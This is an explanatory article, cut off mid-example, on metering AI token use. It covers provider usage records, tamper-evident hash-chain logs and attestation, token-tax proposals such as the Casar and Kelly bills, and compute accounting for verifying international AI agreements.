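# Metering AI inference with tamper-resistant logging devices: how governments could monitor token consumption

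## What a token is and how AI use is counted today

Inference metering means recording how much work trained AI models do for their users, in a form that a public authority can rely on. A meter here is any device or program that keeps this record for an authority, whoever runs it. Some legislators want meters so that they can tax AI use, and some researchers want them so that governments can check whether companies or other countries keep to agreed limits. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one, so they already count tokens for every request they bill that way. Both uses of metering start from this count.

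### Tokens, tokenizers and inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these pieces before the model processes it. Google gives the letter "z" and the word "cat" as examples of single tokens in its guide to the Gemini models, while a long word breaks into several. Its rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

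Each model family has its own tokenizer, so a token count means little without the name of the model, even within one company. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page for its Claude models, the tokenizer in Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens than the older one for the same text.

Images and sound become tokens too. Google counts a small image as 258 tokens and a second of audio as 32. The count for video depends on how the model processes it. An hour-long lecture comes to about 1.08 million tokens if the system processes all of it at a fixed rate, and perhaps 108,000 if the model loads only the parts it needs to answer a question.

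Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training, which sets the model's internal numbers beforehand. The model takes the input tokens and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a stop signal or the output reaches a limit. The model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time, which is a large part of why output costs more than input. Many current models also work through a problem at length in reasoning tokens before they answer. They generate these tokens like any other output, but the user usually sees only a summary, or nothing.

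### From the prompt to the bill

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example. A customer sends a prompt with 500 new tokens and 2,000 that the provider has already processed. The model generates 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer.

The customer's software sends the text to the provider's server through an API, the interface that a company offers to outside programs. The server splits the text into tokens and checks whether the start of the prompt matches anything in its cache, a store of earlier processing that it can reuse. Here it finds the 2,000 tokens in the cache and processes only the other 500. The model then generates an answer, and the server counts the tokens generated and returns the answer with a usage record. The provider's billing system multiplies the number of tokens of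 each kind by the price for that kind.

At Anthropic's prices for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, those quantities would cost:

- 500 input tokens at $4 per million: $0.0020
- 2,000 tokens read from the cache at $0.20 per million: $0.0004
- 3,300 output tokens at $20 per million: $0.0660

The total is $0.0684, of which $0.06 is for reasoning. Writing those 2,000 tokens to the cache in an earlier request would have cost $0.01, 25 times the price of reading them back.

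So almost 88% of this bill is for text that the customer never receives. Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning, that customers pay for all of it and not for the summary, and that the billed output count does not match the tokens they can see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same arrangement. In its sample record, the model generated 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving 162 for the customer to read. Customers can run a tokenizer over their own prompt and the visible answer, but they have to rely on the provider's count for the rest.

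It is less obvious who counts the tokens when a model is sold through a cloud company. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division AWS sells several companies' models, AWS sends the invoice. Anthropic also sells its models through AWS under a second arrangement. There, Anthropic counts the tokens, prices them, subtracts any discount and converts the result into "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each. It reports those units to AWS every hour, and they appear as one line on the customer's AWS bill. An inspector could learn from that bill what the customer paid but not how many tokens they used, because a discount reduces the number of units billed for the same use.

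### What the usage records contain

The table lists the main fields as the four companies documented them in 2026. The Anthropic fields come from *Crear un mensaje*, a page of Anthropic's API reference, and the Bedrock fields come from AWS's *TokenUsage*.

| What the field counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | `input_tokens` | `input_tokens` | `prompt_token_count` | `inputTokens` |
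| Input read from the cache | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cached_tokens` | `cached_content_token_count` | `cacheReadInputTokens` |
| Input written to the cache | `cache_creation_input_tokens` | `cache_write_tokens` (from GPT-5.6 on) | no field | `cacheWriteInputTokens` |
| Output | `output_tokens` | `output_tokens` | `candidates_token_count` | `outputTokens` |
| Reasoning | `thinking_tokens` | `reasoning_tokens` | `thoughts_token_count` | no field |
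| Total | no field | `total_tokens` | `total_token_count` | `totalTokens` |

Anthropic's record also includes the region where the inference ran, the service tier and speed, and the number of web searches and page fetches the model made. Google has a separate field for tokens the model loads through tools. AWS also breaks down cache writes by how long the stored text stays valid.

Companies count the tokens in these rows differently. OpenAI and Google include cached tokens in their input figures, and Google defines its figure as the total effective size of the prompt. Anthropic's `input_tokens` excludes cached tokens, so a customer has to add three fields together to get the whole input, according to a copy of Anthropic's wording in Glitch9's software documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning tokens in their output figures, while Google excludes them from its output field and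 reports them separately, according to *Count tokens for Gemini models*.

Take the seven-cent request again, and suppose that all three tokenizers happened to split the text identically. Someone who adds the "input" field to the "output" field would get 5,800 tokens from OpenAI's record, 3,800 from Anthropic's and 2,800 from Google's, for the same work. An authority that collected these numbers without a common definition would be comparing very little. (AWS's one-line definitions leave it unclear whether its input figure includes cached text.)

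Fields within a single record can also overlap. In another forum thread, *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a customer posted a record with 4,583 input tokens, of which 3,945 were read from the cache and 4,580 were written to it. The two cache figures add up to 8,525, more than the total input, so they cannot be separate parts of it.

Providers also add up these records. OpenAI's *Usage* documents totals by time period, which a customer can break down by project, user, model or API key (the password that a program uses to identify itself). Anthropic offers a similar daily report. Providers have therefore already done most of the bookkeeping for a regulator who wants quarterly totals per customer, but the regulator would have to trust each company to report its totals accurately.

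### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People who argue about metering often want it for different purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, sorts them by function. Monitoring means finding out what the machines are doing, verification means proving that a claim about it is true, and enforcement means restricting or penalising those who break a rule.

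For the request above, monitoring means recording 5,800 tokens in a log. Verification might mean running the same request again on a machine the provider does not control, to see whether 3,000 tokens of reasoning is believable. Enforcement would be a tax demand, a fine or a blocked account. A meter does the monitoring, and it can make verification easier and supply grounds for enforcement. But a law that only requires companies to install meters does not provide for anyone to check the readings or act on them.

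Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and hardware records as deployable now. Their main weaknesses are that they leave out machines that organisations run on their own premises and that nobody adds them up across providers. Ansari rates counters built into AI chips as still needing years of research and development.

A second survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), examines twenty mechanisms for inference and finds that fifteen rest on technology that some large provider already has in production. The rating describes the underlying technology, not a finished tool for regulators, and it holds only if the company running the model cooperates. A government would make a meter compulsory precisely because a company might want to under-report, so it could not count on that cooperation. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

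### The parts of a minimal meter

A usage record becomes something like a meter reading when an outsider can tell who made it, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. The least that this takes is:

1. **A counter.** It sits where requests pass through and adds up the tokens of each one by kind: input, cached, reasoning, visible output.
2. **A clock.** It stamps each record with a time, so that use falls into the right tax year or reporting period. If the operator can set the clock, the operator can move use from one period to another.
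3. **A secret signing key.** The meter uses this long random number to compute a signature for each record. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature came from the secret key and that the record is unchanged. Whoever copies the secret key can forge readings.
4. **A log that can only grow.** The meter adds records at the end and offers no way to edit or remove earlier ones.
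5. **A report.** At fixed intervals the meter sends the authority its totals, along with a short fingerprint of the log as it stands.

The fingerprint in the last step is a commitment, so once the authority has it, the authority can detect any later change to the log. This makes the log tamper-evident. A tamper-resistant device, by contrast, has hardware that makes it hard to alter. Ansari's hardware survey argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, as it is for International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, because no device is absolutely tamper-proof.

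### A hash chain with three records

The usual way to build such a log is a hash chain. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, always the same number for the same data. In a chain, each new hash takes in the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

In a toy version simple enough to work by hand, H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the token count in the new record, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The log starts from h(0) = 1 and records the totals of three requests mentioned above: OpenAI's sample with 1,261 tokens, the seven-cent request with 5,800, and the puzzled customer's request with 4,598.

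- h(1) = remainder of 31 × 1 + 1,261 = 295
- h(2) = remainder of 31 × 295 + 5,800 = 987
- h(3) = remainder of 31 × 987 + 4,598 = 300

The meter sends the authority the third hash, 300. Some weeks later, the operator changes the second record from 5,800 to 800 to pay less tax. If the operator leaves the stored hashes alone, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 972 at the second step, where the log has 987. If the operator recalculates the hashes from that step on to make the log consistent, the third hash becomes 832, which doesn't match the authority's 300. The auditor notices the change in both cases, and the authority has to store only one number, not the records.

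In this toy example, the operator could hide the change by also changing the third record from 4,598 to 4,066, which would make the chain end on 300 again. Finding that replacement takes a minute of arithmetic. Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of records that produces the same hash with these functions.

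The early handover matters as much as the mathematics. Before reporting, an operator who controls the meter and its key can rebuild the entire chain from the first record and sign it again. With monthly reports, the operator has up to a month to do this.

Hash chains solve the problem of later editing, but false entries and missing entries need some other remedy. If the counter had originally recorded 800 instead of 5,800, every hash would still check out. If the operator routed a request around the meter, the log would have no gap for an auditor to find. Numbering the records does not help, because a request gets its number only when the meter logs it.

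Attestation partly protects against false entries. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor. When the processor loads a program, it computes a hash of the code, signs the hash with that key, and sends the result to whoever requests it. If the hash matches that of a meter program the authority has examined, the authority knows which code is doing the counting. This is of little use if the operator can interfere with the program once it is running, so the program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with some version of a TEE. The signing key can be kept inside the TEE, where only the approved program has access to it. Attestation still depends on the chip withstanding attack by its owner, and it covers only requests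 that reach the attested program, not those handled by a machine without a meter.

### What the law requires now

Existing AI law sets thresholds for the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain's emerging, non-statutory approach uses comparable benchmarks. Ansari compares these three regimes in *Beyond Training* and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference.

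The omission matters more than it did when lawmakers chose these thresholds, because a model can now make up for less training with more computation when it is used. In Ansari's illustration, which uses hypothetical figures, a capability takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, and perhaps 10^24 if it samples many answers or reasons at length. The second model would fall below both thresholds however heavily its owner ran it.

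Even for training, the compute figures come from the companies themselves. According to Ansari's hardware survey, none of the three jurisdictions has set up an independent technical way to check whether a developer's reported compute is accurate or whether the developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, but it is not a metering rule. High-risk systems are those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The logs must help people spot risks and follow how the system behaves in operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. When an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must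 give it access to the logs.

The Act does not require these logs to include a token count, a signature or a hash chain, and it does not require regular reports to anyone. The duty does not cover an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. The binding date may therefore have changed, and the current consolidated text gives it.

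None of the three regimes in Ansari's comparison includes a government mandate for inference meters. The comparison covers only those three, so it does not rule out a mandate elsewhere.

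## The case for metering tokens as a tax base

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing people's work. The case for taxing AI use starts from the worry that AI may take over a growing share of that work and reduce this revenue.

### A tax base made of wages

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, such as payroll and income taxes, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), which takes the figure from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Both supporters and critics of AI taxes cite Korinek and Lockwood's January 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Britain, employment-linked taxes bring in over 42% of receipts, according to *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (djarid, 2026), a blog post replying to that paper.

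When a company replaces employees with software, the employees' wages leave the tax base. Some of that money becomes profit, but US law taxes capital more lightly than labour, so Ramzanali sees a real risk that the economy will grow while the tax base that funds public services shrinks. The Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) add in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, that mass unemployment would raise public spending and reduce consumption, cutting sales tax revenue.

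Korinek and Lockwood have a formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the whole economy. Irwin and colleagues reproduce it:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε is the elasticity of the taxable labour base, which measures how strongly that base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40% of income, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 80%, the ceiling drops to about 18%, and it approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100%, whatever the tax rate. The formula doesn't predict that capital's share will rise that far, and Irwin and colleagues don't claim that it will. They call mass unemployment a risk for which the evidence is still early.

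### Taxing where the customer is

If money moves from wages to profits, a government could try to tax the profits. Irwin and colleagues doubt this would work well, because multinational companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. A more immediate problem, according to Ramzanali, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

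A tax on use avoids both problems. When a provider bills a customer in Greece, for example, Greece collects the tax, even if the provider is registered in Delaware and the model runs in Norway. Irwin and colleagues care about this partly for fairness. A few rich countries own most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading AI companies, and without such a tax, other countries would lose wage income to AI and get little back.

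This advantage isn't specific to a token tax, because the revenue from a sales tax on the same bill would also go to the customer's country. The advantage also depends on whether the AI companies' home governments tolerate the tax. Several European countries introduced digital services taxes on much the same principle, and the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw them. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries should act together, and they cite the EU's data protection law and its AI Act as rules that a large bloc pushed through over American opposition. But both of those are regulations, so the digital services taxes are a closer precedent for a token tax.

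### The Oxford proposal

Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on model use, which the provider pays at the point of sale. The tax is a percentage of what the provider charges for tokens. At a rate of 10%, the seven-cent request priced earlier, with its 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, would produce about two-thirds of a cent in tax. Only AI companies with revenue above some threshold would pay, and each family of models would have its own rate to allow for differences between tokenizers and between languages.

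The calculation uses only the size of the charge, so if the invoice is accurate, the tax office can work out the tax without knowing how many tokens the customer used. A token count becomes useful when the invoice is unreliable or when there is no charge per token to tax. Irwin and colleagues concentrate on unreliable reporting by an adversarial company that overcharges its users and under-reports its token counts to the authorities. The lack of a per-token charge may matter just as much, since many consumers pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot or pay nothing.

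To catch under-reporting, Irwin and colleagues propose putting the compute provider, the company that owns the data centre, between the model provider and the government. The compute provider would run its checks in three stages, each taking over if the previous one fails.

The first stage is a black-box count, meaning one made without access to the model's inner workings. Large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it goes on training or inference. The law would make them collect token-level usage data too, in a way that protects privacy, and the tax authority would compare the model provider's reported total with these separate logs. (Where one company owns both the model and the data centre, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined firm. The logs would then no longer be independent of the company they are meant to check.)

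If the token counts can't be trusted, the authority falls back on norm rates. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway, which they say uses norm-based taxes to counter evasion in its resource economy. An independent commission would publish and regularly update the average number of tokens each type of model uses per request, with separate figures for different languages. A provider that reported suspiciously low use would pay tax on the norm. The auditor would then only have to confirm which model handled the requests.

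This example uses invented volumes and the Opus prices used earlier. A provider handles a million requests averaging 3,300 output tokens each. At $20 per million tokens, it charges $66,000 and owes $6,600 in tax, a rate of 10%. If it reported only 800 tokens per request, its tax would fall to $1,600, but an authority using a norm of 3,300 would still charge $6,600. A second provider, whose customers ask short questions that do average 800 tokens, would pay the same $6,600 on sales of $16,000, a rate of 41%. A third, whose customers run long agent tasks averaging 30,000 tokens, would owe $60,000 but could report 3,300 tokens per request and pay $6,600 without attracting attention. Norm rates work best where use varies little around the average, and AI use varies a great deal.

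The last stage is a white-box audit, in which the law requires the company to show third-party auditors how the model generated its output, so that they can confirm the token count. Irwin and colleagues want to keep this audit as a backstop because companies will object that it exposes their intellectual property, which also makes it much harder to pass into law.

They acknowledge that white-box audits would currently be necessary because black-box counts and norm rates are "unsolved problems". They therefore regard only one stage as usable now, and they expect it to be the hardest to legislate. Yet in the same paper they rate the auditability of a token tax as "high" and call it enforceable through existing infrastructure. Those ratings make more sense as hopes for the research they call for, which includes better tests of reported counts and a way to reach companies that run models on their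 own machines.

### The Casar bill

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. The first purpose listed in the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage". The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others to create jobs in areas such as child care and housing.

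Large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the fair market value of the tokens they process and 3% of what they receive for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. These are the starting rates given in *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill summary from PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. Both rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The bill uses the U-4 rate, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. The tax would cover transactions from one year after enactment, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses.

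The two rates interact in a way that bears on whether anyone needs a meter. Take three imaginary companies, each with $100 million in AI revenue:

| Company | Market value of its tokens | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells all its tokens at market price | $100 million | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Gives some away | $150 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
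| Gives most of them away | $400 million | $8 million | $3 million | $8 million |

At the starting rates, the token count doesn't affect the tax until the tokens are worth one and a half times a company's revenue. A company that sells at market price would pay on its revenue, which its accountants already know. The token measure catches companies that give AI away to win users, sell it far below its value or use it heavily themselves.

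Whether the token measure covers free and internal use depends on its wording. PRIA describes it as covering tokens *processed*, while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes it as the value of the tokens that companies *sell*. If only sold tokens count, free and internal use may be excluded, and the token half of the tax would rarely determine the amount owed.

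Neither summary mentions a metering device or a specific duty to keep or report usage records. The summaries may have left these out, or regulation could add record-keeping later, since PRIA says the Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments. Someone would still have to decide, for instance, what a free token is worth before a company could calculate what it owed.

The rule differs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Casar's office, the company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A token meter could not show whether a company had used a model for that purpose. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief by Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, describes the same difficulty with taxes on job replacement in general. A law firm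 that adopts AI may hire fewer junior lawyers without dismissing anybody, and when a company does cut jobs, the cause may be AI, a recession, a merger or falling demand.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. That is true of the rate increases, which only rising unemployment would trigger, but a booming AI industry would still pay the starting rate of 2% or 3% at full employment.

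### The Kelly bill

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. The bill is aimed at the largest technology companies and would create taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into a fund for worker programmes, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on it the next day.

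Kelly's tax on AI use is based on the data that AI generates, not on tokens. Leahey (2026) shared a Bloomberg Tax commentary that criticizes the bill for putting a price on "computational processing" but defining a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. In plain English text, 10 kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens, using Google's rule of thumb of four characters per token. A company would therefore need to count bytes, which its billing system may not do.

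Roll Call gives no rate for any of the three taxes, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer the publication's question about how much they would raise. The article also does not mention usage records, reports to the tax authority or metering devices. The bill itself may include those details or, like Casar's, leave them to regulation.

### Supporters, and the alternative of VAT

Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, back Casar's bill, and Ramzanali spoke in favour of it. In August 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called for a tax on AI tokens and robots, arguing that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports Gates's view and an offer from Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company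 DuckDuckGo, to pay a 10% tax on the tokens his company uses. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes that the government start collecting the tax at once, put the money in a lockbox and decide later how best to support displaced workers. He argues that some people will lose their jobs before new ones appear, and that the new jobs will often go to other people. Delaying the spending decision answers the objection that nobody yet knows what help will be needed, but the proposal is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that the job losses will come.

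Governments outside the United States are also looking for ways to tax AI, and many of them have a value-added tax (VAT), which sellers charge at every step of the supply chain and which the US federal government lacks. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that one expert, Lockwood, is open to a token tax, while another, Bray, would rather extend VAT to digital services that existing laws don't cover. Bray argues that a special tax on AI would harm innovation and that consumers would end up paying it. Extending VAT would let a country tax foreign AI companies' sales to its residents without counting tokens.

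### Taxing a business input

Economists have a general reason to be wary of a token tax. Many buyers of tokens are businesses that use them to make something else, and taxing what businesses buy can push them into wasteful choices. Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 worth of tokens or $105 worth of older software. A 10% tax raises the price of the tokens to $110, so the firm picks the software. The job now uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects no token tax on it.

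Supporters of robot taxes reply that labour taxes already distort the choice. In the previous example, the alternative to $100 of tokens was older software. If it is instead a worker who costs the firm $105, of which $20 is tax on labour, the firm buys the tokens. Without taxes, the worker would cost $85 and the firm would hire them. A 10% token tax raises the price of the tokens to $110, so the firm hires the worker despite the labour tax. Irwin and colleagues call this restoring neutrality between human and automated labour. The same token tax did damage in the previous example because the tokens weren't competing with a taxed worker, and meter readings can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

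Part of the distortion also comes from the rules on tax deductions. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a company that spends $500,000 on a machine with one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years. Under the 2025 tax law, the first can deduct the whole sum in the year it buys the machine, while the second deducts it over the ten years. With AI rented by the token, the data centre's owner gets this advantage and the customer does not, since the customer normally deducts its token bills as they arise, just like wages. Legislators could remove the advantage by changing the deduction rules, without metering tokens.

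Korinek and Lockwood's answer to the input problem is to tax final consumption. They distinguish two stages of an AI-driven economy, as Irwin and colleagues summarise them. In the first, labour's share of income falls sharply but people still do most of the consuming, so taxes on consumption can replace the lost revenue without discouraging saving or investment in AI. In the second, AI systems both produce and consume, and governments would have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to take. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* draws on the same paper to separate taxes on the final users of AI from taxes on computing resources, and attacks only the second kind. (The Tax Foundation describes Korinek and Lockwood as having advocated taxes on "token generation" and robots, among other things. That fits with the rest if the token tax falls on final buyers only.)

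Irwin and colleagues accept this and exempt business use, so a chatbot that one company sells to another would be untaxed. The exemption answers the efficiency objection, but it also removes much of the original argument for the tax. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax because it is a business user, so the tax would not help balance the costs of AI and human workers, which is the purpose of a robot tax. The insurer's customers wouldn't pay it either, because they buy insurance, not tokens. In a country that charges VAT on insurance, VAT would at least apply to the price of the policy. A token tax limited to final consumers would apply to little besides chatbot subscriptions.

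The paper isn't consistent on this point. Irwin and colleagues want economists to model how the tax would raise costs for companies that replace workers with AI, and they worry about companies that host their own models to avoid it, but most of those companies would owe nothing under the proposed exemption. The exemption would also make the records harder to keep, because none of the usage-record fields described earlier shows whether the customer is a business or a private person. The provider would have to find that out and add it to each account.

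The published accounts of Casar's bill mention no general exemption for business customers, and its rule for open-weight models targets employers who cut labour costs. So the bill deliberately taxes a business input. At 2% or 3%, the tax would probably cause little distortion, but it would also raise little revenue. At the 3% rate, raising $1 billion would require about $33 billion of AI sales, and raising the $30 billion that Kelly's fund would start with would require $1 trillion.

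Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that legislators have been choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax on AI should achieve. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the two expect a special AI tax to slow adoption and perhaps raise too little to help much with the national debt. They would rather tax capital in general more heavily, because they expect AI's gains to go there. The blogger djarid also wants to tax capital more, and objects that Korinek and Lockwood's plan moves the burden from workers to consumers while protecting AI capital.

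To avoid slowing adoption, Irwin and colleagues suggest that the government could phase the tax in, exempt small firms and start charging only once AI produces transformative growth or profits. Until then, prices could keep falling and use could keep spreading. But they also want the law in place early, because they fear a state that depends on AI revenue will lose its reasons to look after its citizens. A legislature could do both by passing the tax now and setting a trigger for when it takes effect. Casar's proposal partly does this, with a low rate from the start that rises automatically with unemployment.

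The audits, the commission and the constant updating of norms would also cost money. Wamhoff and colleagues think a token tax might be relatively easy to administer because providers already track tokens for billing, but they find it troubling that Congress would be taxing a unit that private companies define and can change. Irwin and colleagues concede that the bureaucracy would be expensive but argue that the cost would be tiny compared with the revenue governments stand to lose, though they estimate neither amount.

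## The case for metering inference to enforce safety rules and treaties

Some researchers in AI safety and arms control want inference meters to help enforce limits on dangerous AI, rather than to raise revenue. They expect governments to seek these limits through domestic law or agreements with rivals, and they expect the limits to fail if nobody can check compliance. Existing thresholds would not be enough because they count only training compute, and extra inference can make up for less training.

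### Capability that comes from inference

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates how much extra inference is worth. Using ten times as much computation on a task often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training, the long first stage of training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

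Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations and then runs it with 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. Each factor of ten in inference adds 0.7 to the exponent, so the model performs roughly as if its training had taken almost 10^27 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the law counts only the 10^24 operations used in training.

Ansari lists three other ways to build a strong model under a training threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model. Unlike these, extra inference needs no further training, so better training records would not reveal it.

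Ord's exchange rate has limits. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The gains are also largest in work such as maths and programming, where answers can be checked. But when Ord wrote in early 2025, models were already becoming able to use more computation before the gains levelled off. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

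Legislators could try to add inference to the existing training thresholds. Ord sees a difficulty, because a training threshold identifies dangerous models, while a combined threshold would depend on how somebody uses the model, so the same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not for another. Ord does not propose a meter, but a regulator who wanted such a rule would have to observe use, and a meter is one way to do that.

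There is also a lot of inference to observe. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference takes about four times as much computation as training, and expects its share to grow. If strong performance needs heavy inference, someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one still has to find the chips to run it. In that case, applying rules to the chips would be more useful than applying them to the model file. But Ord points out that companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so watching the largest data centres would catch a smaller share of inference than of training.

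### Why rival states would want to be checked

A government may be willing to restrict its AI companies only if rival governments do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that holds back alone can weaken its own AI industry and still face the dangers of other states' systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. A deal becomes possible if each side can see what the other is doing. The paper cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union could conclude partly because new ways of verifying missiles had appeared.

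Both works concern agreements that states might make in future. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Both works borrow two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party that has to show it is keeping the rules and "verifier" for the party that checks.

### Rules that a meter would serve

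The simplest rule is a cap on total use, which would limit how much AI work a company or country could do in a day, whichever models it ran. Harack and colleagues also consider capping each user's test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. To enforce that cap, the provider would have to know who its users are, because one customer could otherwise exceed it by opening several accounts.

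Another possible rule is a ban on undeclared training. Training and inference can run on the same chips, so a company could report that a cluster was serving customers while using it to train a new model. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier concerned only with training can establish how much of the computation went to training and how much to other work, then examine the training, without having to check every answer the cluster produces.

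The boundary between training and inference is not always clear, though. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. Two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other, calling the model thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of its own search, and repeated the process with the improved version. Much of this work is inference. Ord thinks AI companies could improve language models in a similar way. A meter that logged only "inference" would record such a project correctly without revealing that it was producing a stronger model. To enforce a training ban, the verifier would also need to know what the output was used for.

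A treaty could also allow only approved models to run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, includes this among several sample rules for an agreement between the United States, China and others. Developers would give an independent body a commitment to each version of a model during and after training, and would need approval before using the finished system, even inside the company. The meter would then have to identify the model behind each request. The sample rules also ban certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers forbidden work by an approved model the hardest violation to catch, because everything except the content looks legitimate.

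### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is a way to look for hidden work on chips the verifier already knows about. Baker and colleagues describe three versions. The first goes like this:

1. The owner declares its chips and all the work it ran on them.
2. The verifier measures how many hours the chips were active, for instance with an electricity meter on each server.
3. The verifier checks that the declared work really happened, and calculates how many operations it needed.
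4. The verifier converts those operations into chip-hours and subtracts them from the measured hours.

The conversion uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. It is the hard part of the formula to estimate, because it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, hardware and software, and nobody can read it directly off the chip.

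Suppose a hypothetical cluster of 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips is active all day. Each chip can do at most 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. The chips run a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training), which needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Baker and colleagues use these chip and model figures in a cost estimate. The cluster's size, the 50% utilisation and the declared total are invented, and the example treats input and output tokens alike.

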